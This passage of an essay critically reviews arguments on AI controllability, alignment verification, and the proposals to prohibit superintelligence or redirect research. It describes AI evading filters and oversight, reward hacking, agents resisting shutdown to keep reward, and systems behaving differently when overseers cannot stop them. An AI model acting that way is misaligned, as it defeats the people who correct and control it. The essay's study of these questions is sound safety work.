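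A similar result holds for finite running times. For any time limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but a safe system must answer "don't know" on it unless the system itself runs for nearly T steps. The problem also remains when less than perfect accuracy is required. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always finish and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For each such system, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. Training a new version of A that can handle G does not help, because the new version has its own G.

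"Safe" in this theorem means never making a false claim, which has little to do with harm. A system that answers "don't know" to everything is safe, and one that truthfully explains how to make a poison may be too. People would also fail to meet the theorem's definition of AGI. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" She can't truthfully say yes or no, so she stays silent. Bob, who trusts her, can correctly say that she will not answer no. Alice lacks general intelligence by this standard, because Bob can solve a problem about her that she can't. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and a later version of their paper replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning".

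They acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem is no reason for a regulator to reject an AI checker that abstains on puzzles about itself, but it would be a reason to distrust a vendor who promised a checker that never errs and never abstains on questions a person could answer.

### How much people would have to agree on

Before anyone can check whether a system is aligned, the people involved and the system have to agree on what it should do. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this takes. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect nearly the same value. "Nearly" means that their expectations differ by at most ε, with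 a probability greater than 1 − δ. In the worst case, they need to exchange at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Twice as many objectives require twice as many bits, and twice as many agents four times as many. Greater precision is cheap by comparison. The bound holds for every method of communication and for agents with unlimited computing power, so a more intelligent AI would not get around it.

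The bound is manageable for ordinary numbers. With 1,000 objectives (M), 100 agents (N) and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 66 million bits if the constant is around one. That is 8 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. The bound grows with N² because every agent has to agree with every other, and people may not need their AI systems to agree among themselves. It becomes prohibitive only when M is enormous, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. This is why Nayebi calls encoding "all human values" intractable and recommends choosing a small set of objectives.

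A stronger bound includes D, the number of states that an objective can distinguish. For a broad class of methods in which no single message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly, the cost is at least

Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits,

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. D can be huge, since 300 yes-or-no facts about a situation already give 2^300 states. For agents with limited computing power who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi proves that the cost can grow exponentially in D, because the disagreement may concern a state so rare that samples almost never include it.

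Nayebi's theorem shows that no feasible amount of sampling covers every rare state in a large state space. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for, therefore remains possible, but the theorem does not show that a given system will do it. Nayebi's conclusion that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in such spaces is stronger than this result supports. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the states where a failure would be dangerous. The paper also proves that agreement is always achievable in the model, and describes its results as grounds for "cautious optimism", but people and machines could agree on a bad objective with little effort.

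### Whether training can reach a safe system

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* argues that the safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero and that training will therefore almost never find one. A set with measure zero takes up no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper, so a point chosen at random has no chance of landing on it. This is a much stronger claim than that safety is hard to check. If it were right, money spent on training AI to be safe would be wasted.

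In the proof, a network's safety margin is the distance from its inputs to the nearest point where its decision would change, and the network counts as safe if this margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a slight adjustment to the weights can always reduce the margin, so that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin changes continuously with the weights. If a network's margin is above ε, every sufficiently small adjustment therefore leaves it above ε. All the networks in a small ball around that network are then safe, so the set of safe networks has positive volume. Even if every safe network did have unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it, the safe set could still have positive volume, just as the numbers that are not fractions take up the entire length of the number line although every stretch of it contains fractions.

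In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) were safe, meaning that their probability of hazard was below the chosen threshold of 0.01. If safe policies formed a set of measure zero, a random sample would be expected to contain none, yet Yao presents this result as support for the theorem.

Even if the safe set did have measure zero, training could still reach it, because training does not choose parameters at random. For example, only one combination of slope and intercept gives a straight line through two given data points, so the set of correct answers has measure zero. A random guess has zero probability of hitting it, but anyone can calculate it, and gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can get arbitrarily close to it.

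Yao also proves that a typical smooth training path misses the safe set altogether, but the proof requires the set to be thinner than measure zero alone implies. An ideal sheet of paper and an ideal thread both have zero volume, yet a fly crossing a room can easily pass through the sheet and will almost certainly miss the thread. Yao assumes as an axiom that the safe set is like the thread. The theorem also concerns paths unrelated to the safe set, whereas developers design training to lead there. They may fail, since the training signal can reward the wrong thing, but the theorem does not show whether they will.

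The proof that verification is hard is much better, but Yao overstates its reach. It applies when the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits, so the hard range shrinks as systems grow. At a tolerance of one in a billion, which high-stakes uses might require, the proof covers only inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer could try all 537 million of those. Yao mistakenly says that this tolerance falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. For larger systems, a few billion random tests could establish such a rate with reasonable confidence, provided the tests resemble the inputs the system will meet in use. Yao objects that a capable misaligned AI would search for the exceptions, and no random sample can rule that out.

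| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of neural-network verification | P ≠ NP; the verifier must handle every ReLU network | A verifier that is sound, complete and fast |
| Agarwal, limit on testing | The tester sees only the outputs for finitely many inputs, and alignment also depends on the others | Certifying every aligned system and no misaligned one from tests alone |
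| Ball and colleagues, filters on prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much faster than the model and cannot see its weights | An external filter that works for every model |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | "Safe" means never making a false claim; people assume that the system is safe | A system that also solves every problem for which people have a proven solution |
| Nayebi | Worst-case objectives and beliefs; all N agents must nearly agree on all M objectives | Guaranteed agreement with fewer than the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits |
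| Yao, safe policies have measure zero | Unsafe networks lie close to every safe one | Nothing, because the proof fails |

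## The case for prohibiting AI that cannot be controlled

It does not follow from any theorem about programs that governments should ban anything. People who want to prohibit superintelligence have to add premises of their own, and most of their arguments fit this outline:

1. People cannot keep control of a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controls could well kill everyone, or permanently deprive people of power over their own future.
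3. Nobody could recover from such an outcome, so a single failure is final.
4. People are able to leave superintelligence unbuilt.

They conclude that nobody should build it.

The case for prohibition depends on the premise that humanity could not recover from a single failure. People keep flying after aircraft crash because investigators find out what went wrong and engineers fix it. Few people would accept that way of learning if one crash could kill everyone on Earth. A technology with a 1% chance each year of causing a recoverable accident will cause about one per century on average, which may be acceptable. If the accident is extinction, the same annual risk gives humanity only about a 37% chance of surviving the century.

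Still, the permanence of extinction does not mean that control has to be perfect. If the annual risk of extinction started at 1% and halved every year, humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. A 2% chance of extinction is clearly better than a 63% chance, although Yampolskiy writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety".

Advocates of a ban disagree about why people cannot keep control of advanced AI. Some think control is impossible in principle, while others think it is out of reach with present methods and in the time available.

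### Control as impossible in principle

Yampolskiy's argument that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones is a regress:

1. A mechanism that controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence.
2. Such a mechanism would be a superintelligence too, so people would have to control it as well.
3. People would therefore need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one.

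The argument depends on its first step, and Yampolskiy does little to support it beyond asserting that whoever is more intelligent will be in control. But programmers can restrict a chess program to legal moves without playing as well as it does. He would answer that every safety mechanism has flaws and that a superintelligence will find them. His proposed "Fundamental Thesis of Security" is that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could refute this, because a system that has never failed might still fail later. It is still a sensible rule of thumb for computer security, and if a single failure is irreversible, even one that comes late is a serious problem.

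His policy proposals are milder than his conclusion would suggest. He writes that people should consider "limited moratoriums" and partial bans on certain types of AI, and that they should be able to reverse whatever they decide. But if no superintelligence can be controlled, a limited moratorium on building one makes little sense, because the problem would remain when the moratorium expired. A limited moratorium makes more sense for less capable systems, since he leaves open whether those can be controlled.

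Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue from evolutionary pressure on machines, in what they call substrate-needs convergence:

1. A fully general AI would be machinery that learns, and that makes and maintains all its own parts without people.
2. Its parts would vary. Those that happened to change their surroundings in ways that helped them last and multiply would become more common.
3. Machinery does well in conditions that would kill people. It needs no oxygen, for example, and tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures.
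4. No control system could detect and correct enough of these changes, because its signals are a tiny part of all the physical effects that the machinery has.

They conclude that the machinery would in time make the planet unlivable for people, and that nobody should ever come close to building it.

Ellen and Landry expect machines to drift regardless of the goals their designers gave them, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without intending to. Their argument does not assume that the machines want to harm anyone. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough.

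The premise about temperatures is weaker than it looks, because a machine that works in extreme heat and cold also works at room temperature, so its toughness gives it no need to change the climate. The more serious worry is that self-sufficient machinery would gain nothing by keeping the climate as people need it, and might cover the land with factories. Selection also requires variations that persist from one copy to the next. Engineers can make digital copying extremely reliable, although machinery that keeps learning would have other sources of variation. The phrase "in time" could mean fifty years or fifty thousand, which would call for very different policies.

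Ellen and Landry define general AI by its self-sufficiency, so their argument also supports a different ban from Yampolskiy's. That ban would cover an industry that can rebuild itself without human workers, even if no machine in it is especially intelligent, but not a highly intelligent system that depends on people for its chips and electricity.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, think that the most basic problem is prediction. To know that a system is aligned, people must be able to predict whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. They accept that the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues leaves room for checkers that work on particular systems, so they look for an argument that would rule those out too:

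1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has deliberated.
2. A method for predicting whether a highly intelligent system will act safely would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could apply the method to itself.
3. The system could then predict some of its own decisions with certainty, which contradicts the first premise.

Therefore, no such method exists.

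They have no proof of the first premise, but defend it with the intuition that an agent has to weigh its reasons to learn which choice they support. This is plausible for close decisions. But people can be certain that a chess program will make only legal moves even if they can't predict which ones, and a safety check might need only that kind of certainty.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not rule out predictions that are merely very probable, since a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. But they argue that with stakes this high, such predictions would need provable margins of error, which nobody can supply for systems of this kind. They also cite the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, and take it to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the thing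 it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI and just as hard to predict. But the theorem, as Yampolskiy quotes it, concerns regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", and a thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature without otherwise resembling the room.

Because so much rests on intuition, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place it on whoever wants to deploy the system. They write that if their argument survives scrutiny, it is a decisive reason not to deploy, even if nobody can turn it into a formal proof. This is reasonable if failure is irreversible, for the same reason that an airline grounds a plane without waiting for proof that it will crash.

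In that case, they would have AI safety researchers work on preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence. Researchers would need to identify dangerous work, and governments would need to suppress it. As computers improve, this could mean legal limits on the power of personal computers, a surveillance state, or locks built into the hardware. They admit that none of these options is appealing, and they say their argument, in its current form, should not discourage anyone from doing safety research.

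### Control as out of reach for now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt but does not claim that control is impossible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty opens with the prediction that if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods", the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Together with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, it gives the following argument:

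1. Nobody can make a superhuman AI safe with present methods.
2. The methods have to work on the first critical try, because nobody would survive to make a second.
3. States do not want to fall behind their rivals, so without an agreement someone is likely to build such an AI before better methods exist.
4. An agreement could hold everyone back while researchers look for a safe design.

MIRI concludes that states should prohibit superintelligence for now.

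The second premise is true by definition if a critical try is one that kills everyone when it fails. The argument then depends on how much people can learn beforehand. If the first dangerous system closely resembles the last harmless one, researchers get many informative attempts at controlling weaker systems. If it behaves very differently, for instance because it can tell when its overseers are unable to stop it, success with its predecessors may be little evidence that the same methods will work. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect smaller accidents to serve as a warning unless AI advances extremely fast. Such accidents would make a ban easier to pass, but engineers could also learn from them, which weakens the case for a ban.

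*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement. It would stop development until AI can advance without catastrophic risks. Scher and colleagues include geopolitical instability and misuse among these risks, as well as human extinction caused by a misaligned system. Solving the control problem would therefore not be enough to end the halt, because a dictator could still use a perfectly obedient superintelligence.

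The treaty's terms show how much weight MIRI gives to the idea that failure would be irreversible. The treaty would prohibit all training runs above 10^24 operations, although by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. As a last resort, it would let states attack facilities where someone was developing superintelligence, which creates a risk of war that few people would accept to prevent an accident they expected to survive.

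Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, comes closer to saying that control is impossible. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) says that meaningful human control has five parts. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not do this with a superintelligence:

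- Control is a contest, and the superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy.
- Even if it were perfectly aligned, people would be too slow and limited to direct it in any meaningful way.
- Competition pushes companies and countries to delegate more to AI and to neglect controls.

He illustrates the gap in speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that she can lose control without anyone being disloyal, because well-meaning employees work around her when she is hardly ever available. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds such systems, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and the arguments increasingly hard to rebut.

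The executive could require her signature on every decision. The company would then move at her pace and lose business to rivals whose executives sign less, and she would still lack time to understand what she signed. A rule binding every company would at least remove the pressure from rivals. The analogy therefore supports an international agreement better than it supports the claim that control is impossible.

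Aguirre writes that a controlled superintelligence might in theory be possible if developers used formally verified systems and expanded their abilities gradually and with extreme care, which would mean reversing nearly all current priorities. *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, along with strict liability for the most dangerous systems. The proposal targets AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would leave developers free to build powerful tools that lack this combination.

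### When a ban would end

If superintelligence is impossible to control in principle, a ban on it should be permanent, because no amount of research would make it safe. The ban could still end if someone refuted the argument that control is impossible. Yampolskiy says the only way to disprove his findings is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible, so even a supporter of a permanent ban has a reason to let researchers look for such a proof.

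The halt MIRI proposes would end when people can build superintelligence safely. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gives the need for time to develop safe AI as one motive for a treaty. But the theorems on verification suggest that a safe design might exist without anyone being able to certify it. In that case, if the law required proof of safety, a ban meant to be temporary would become permanent.

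Aguirre writes that people might eventually choose to build more "sovereign" systems that resemble wise benefactors rather than tools, once they have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that choice. In the same essay he calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable", so he presumably means a deliberate decision to hand over control to something people have good reason to trust. A ban would then end because people no longer needed control, so even someone who thinks control is impossible could accept ending it.

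Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a newer proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 on the grounds that people can slow its development but cannot prevent it. This would give researchers about 14 years. Yudkowsky, who imagined having 200 years, would presumably want much longer. If control is impossible, the delay would only postpone the catastrophe, though the extra years of human life would still be valuable.

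Someone can support a halt without deciding whether control is impossible or only very difficult, because either view is a reason to halt this year. People who hold these views differ over whether to use the time to look for a solution or to make the ban last.

### Parents, firms and states

People with less ability or knowledge often direct people with more. A baby gets its parents to feed it, shareholders employ managers who understand the business better than they do, and elected politicians give orders to generals and central bankers. If this works, AI's greater intelligence cannot by itself make control impossible.

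Yampolskiy himself discusses the example of babies. Parents look after babies because they care about them, and the babies are much better off for it but are not in control. He thinks humanity has to choose between being cared for in this way and staying in charge. The example shows that a weaker party can benefit from a stronger one that shares its interests, and someone who wanted only a good outcome might be content with that.

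Firms and states are harder for him to dismiss, because shareholders do sometimes replace a manager who knows far more than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such delegation works when those who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. A parliament can do this with a central bank because the difference in ability is limited, and it can hire other economists to check the bank's work. A superintelligence would understand the people delegating to it far better than they understood it.

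Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing powers against six requirements, including accountability, legitimacy and the ability to correct it. The system fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, but Rost sees no such remedy for the other two: citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions, and they would live under a power they could not effectively contest. The usual safeguards would also tend to fail together. Courts, auditors and voters check a human official more or less independently, but they would all depend on the same limited human ability to see what a superintelligence was doing.

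This is a good reply for government by AI. It less clearly applies to a superintelligence that designs medicines and has no authority over anyone, because people could judge it partly by whether the medicines work. Rost does not argue for a ban either, and regards prevention and better governance as complementary.

Shareholders and parliaments also have something their agents need. A manager wants a salary, and a general needs soldiers who will obey. An AI that depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips would be in a similar position until it could supply these things itself. Ellen and Landry's argument begins at that point. This suggests that self-sufficiency may matter as much as intelligence in deciding what to prohibit.

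Delegating to people also fails quite often. Managers ruin companies and generals seize power. People accept this because another company takes over the business and most countries eventually recover from a coup. Even a good record of controlling cleverer people would therefore not settle whether to build a superintelligence, if humanity could not recover from a single failure.

### The argument before lawmakers

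Yampolskiy presented a set of slides, *Future with AI*, to Kentucky legislators in September 2023. In them, he asks whether the control problem is solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable or undecidable. Under the heading "Uncontrollable", he quotes Alan Turing, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others. Quotations are easier to follow than theorems but are much weaker evidence. He told the legislators that he was not a lobbyist and aimed to inform them, and the text of the slides does not call for a ban.

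In Britain, the House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron put down a question for 8 January about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, according to a briefing by the House of Lords Library. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that may evade human oversight. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked on 29 January whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support.

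Hunt relied on expert warnings and the race between companies rather than on any proof that control is impossible. To show that rivals can agree, he pointed to Cold War nuclear treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. This is a good precedent for making a rule before the technology arrives, but the 14-day limit was simple to apply, and nobody has an equally simple test for when an AI is about to become superintelligent.

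Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope" and argued that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines could have wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and people could shut them down safely. The conditions for lifting his moratorium would be even harder to check than MIRI's.

Doubts in the debate were mainly about whether a ban would work. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that the danger was real and thought a moratorium "highly desirable", but did not believe it was possible in the short term while Donald Trump was US president. Lord Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced. He suggested a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and asked the government to consult on whether to require companies by law to open their models to safety testing.

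The UK government rejected the call for a moratorium on superintelligence. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports a minister as saying that Britain could best protect itself from future harms by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI. Leadership might give Britain more influence over safety, but it would not protect the country from a superintelligence that someone built elsewhere and could not control. Five days later, Lord Leong told the House, on the government's behalf, that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

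## The case for redirecting research and design

Some people who accept the theorems favor design restrictions over a ban. If no method can check every system, they argue, engineers should build only the kinds that some method can check. Structural engineers already work this way. They have no formula for predicting whether an arbitrary heap of steel will stand, so they build from beams and joints whose behavior they can calculate.

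Most of the proposals still seek a guarantee, but for a narrower set of systems. Two of them, a population of diverse AIs and more resilient institutions, give up the guarantee and aim to limit the damage when a system fails.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but stress that this limit applies to arbitrary AIs. Engineers who start with a few components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, can build infinitely many systems that also have it.

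Halting is the most important property in the paper. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it has finitely many layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Its input length is also limited, so whether it is aligned is decidable in principle. Someone could run it on every input and use a *judge function*, a program that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable.

Nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt, so Melo and colleagues recommend filtering its outputs. The judge inspects each output as the network produces it, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore never gives an answer that the judge would reject, but it runs more slowly and loses some accuracy. The difficulty then lies in writing the judge, which the paper assumes somebody has already done. Melo and colleagues say that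 defining it is the main obstacle in practice. Even a good judge of single answers could miss a harmful plan spread over several answers that look harmless on their own.

Agents are harder, because a program that calls a language model in a loop may run forever even if every call ends. One remedy is a counter that forces the program to stop. Another is to make running time costly to the agent, by giving it the utility function

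U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t).

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with the running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. Melo and colleagues use the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. A broom with this utility function would eventually get more utility by stopping.

The counter is the more reliable remedy because it stops the program whatever its goal. The penalty works only if training has given the program this utility function, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Neither remedy stops a second program that the first one launched before halting.

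Halting is also not quite enough to make safety decidable. A program that always halts can be designed so that it is unsafe on some input exactly when another program halts, as in the example of the upgrade that adds one to every output. Deciding whether all such programs are safe would therefore require solving the halting problem. The inputs have to be limited too, as they are for the networks in the paper. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system may still be misaligned even if its alignment is decidable.

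Gumbau Mezquita objects that this approach settles safety only for one fixed structure. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order logic statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run ending in a halt. If the program never halts, no finite structure fits the description, so the statement's negation is true in all of them. Anyone who could generate the full list could therefore confirm that a program never halts by waiting for that negation to appear.

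It may be possible to check a safety property on any particular finite machine, but no algorithm can determine, for every property, whether it holds on all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that modifies itself needs the wider guarantee because it may become a different finite machine.

But engineers don't have to run all finite machines at once. They could halt the system after each change and check the new version before starting it. Gumbau Mezquita considers such an arrangement, in which the AI must prove an action safe before taking it, and objects that the system would sit idle during checks and have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. These drawbacks don't make the arrangement impossible, but a company whose competitors never pause might still find them too great.

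### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, respond mainly to the limits of testing. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Test results also go out of date. A million safe miles by a driverless car would be weaker evidence of its safety next year if human drivers learned to drive more aggressively around such cars.

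What they propose is a family of methods that have three components in common:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a certificate, open to audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate together and decide how much risk to accept. Developers of sufficiently risky systems would then have to show that they met that standard. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of structures later brought the failure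 rate below 0.4% per decade.

Verification is hard in the worst case, as the results on neural networks show, but designers can choose systems that come with a proof. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If designers confirm that it always falls, they know the system will settle down and do not have to trace every path it could take. Finding such a function may be very difficult, but checking one is usually much easier. Designers can therefore use an untrusted AI to find the function and a small, trusted program to check it.

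Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Suppose an AI helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. Anyone building the world model before the pathogen appeared would have had no reason to include it.

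If a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is below one in a million provided that the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall chance of disaster can only be guaranteed to be below about 1%. More work on the proof would hardly lower that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in their definition. It allows a range of world models instead of a single one, and says the models should exaggerate possible effects where feasible, so that a guarantee still holds if reality is somewhat worse than expected. But a model conservative enough to allow for undiscovered pathogens might rule out the company's protein work altogether. The approach therefore suits power grids, where engineers know most of what can go wrong, much better than it suits an assistant that anyone can ask about anything.

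### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research program that Dalrymple designed. The program originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that blocks unsafe actions.

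The program has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. ARIA canceled a competition to select a team it would pay to develop specialized AI for the program, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

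Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. By early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027.

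The program has largely moved from guaranteeing the behavior of AI to guaranteeing the things that AI makes, which is more tractable. A firewall can be specified fairly precisely, and a proof that its code is correct holds whether or not the code's author is trustworthy. In an American military research program, attackers failed to break formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real systems such as a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs has historically risen steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI will reduce it.

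None of this shows that anyone can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI itself. Ammann lists as an open question how much an AI that is not reliably aligned can help people with this work.

### A short list of safety values

Nayebi's result on agreement makes it hopeless to encode all human values, but does not rule out encoding a few. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi chooses five goals meant to make an agent corrigible, or willing to let its overseers correct, modify or shut it down. The agent should defer to people, preserve their ability to switch it off, tell the truth, avoid large side effects, and earn a limited reward for doing its task.

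An agent that maximizes only its task reward has a reason to resist being switched off, since it gets no reward afterwards. Nayebi keeps the five goals separate and weights them so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task can never earn more than 1 point and disobeying a shutdown order loses 10, disobeying leaves the agent worse off however well the task is going. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple game in which an AI may know things that its overseer does not. Nayebi also proves a limit on the probability of a violation when the agent acts over many steps, creates other agents and has learned its goals only approximately.

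The agent defers to people even when this makes it perform its task worse. It is also no better than the people it defers to, so it would help malicious people do harm.

The main doubt is whether training can instill the five goals. The theorem still holds if the agent has learned them with small errors, but an agent that searches hard for reward may find the situations where the errors are large. Nayebi also proves that if attackers can alter the agent, no algorithm can tell for every altered version whether it will ever stop being corrigible. The answer is to check the agent's behavior over a limited number of steps, which can be done efficiently. This resembles the time limits that Melo and colleagues recommend and has the same drawback, because it does not cover anything the agent does afterwards.

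### Systems that do less

Another way to avoid an uncontrollable agent is to build AI systems that are not agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler suggested that people could get everything they want from superintelligence through AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. One system might design circuits and another might translate contracts, but none would pursue long-term goals of its own.

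Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system that would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

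These proposals give up generality or autonomy to avoid the limits on certifying general systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks only narrow AI can be permanently certified as safe. He defines narrow systems as those that people can describe in a decidable logic, meaning one in which an algorithm can settle every statement, such as the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. The same theory for whole numbers is undecidable, but this difference is a poor guide to danger, because a program that only multiplies whole numbers is about as narrow as a program can be.

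He is more useful on the tradeoffs of particular restrictions. An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead is easier to check but cannot foresee the long-term consequences of its actions. An "oracle" that answers questions and has no access to networks or machinery can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. This provides some protection, though less than it sounds if those people do whatever it recommends.

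However, users can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A short program can do this automatically. Services have a similar problem, because a company that connects a hundred of them has built a larger system that nobody has checked.

Bengio's guardrail is a partial reply, since it is meant to restrain agents that other people will build anyway. But it would have to be capable enough to restrain them. Ball and colleagues proved that some models can defeat any filter much weaker than themselves, so a weak guardrail could not be guaranteed to restrain a powerful agent.

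### Many AIs that disagree

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) give up on perfect alignment and propose using misalignment instead. They want many AI agents with different aims. One might maximize human welfare, another might follow strict rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. No agent would be in charge, because a coordinator would be one more agent that nobody could fully control. They hope the agents closest to human interests would cooperate to stop any other from dominating.

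They tested part of this idea in ten debates among language models on ethical questions such as euthanasia. In one version, a human expert tried to unsettle a group of models that the paper classes as proprietary. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, argued against the other open models in their group. The models took turns until a debate reached 50 comments or 45 minutes, or became repetitive. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, measuring meaning, emotional tone and complexity to detect changes of opinion.

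The proprietary models seldom changed their positions, while the open ones changed theirs often and covered a wider range of ideas, which fell into more than a dozen clusters of meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models are easier to steer and that such diversity makes a population of AIs more resilient.

The debates do not support the second conclusion. They measured how much the models' opinions varied, not whether any model prevented another from doing harm. Contrarian models could sway the others, which is at least as worrying as reassuring, since a malicious agent could do the same. The comparison between the groups is also weak, because one group faced a human and the other faced other models.

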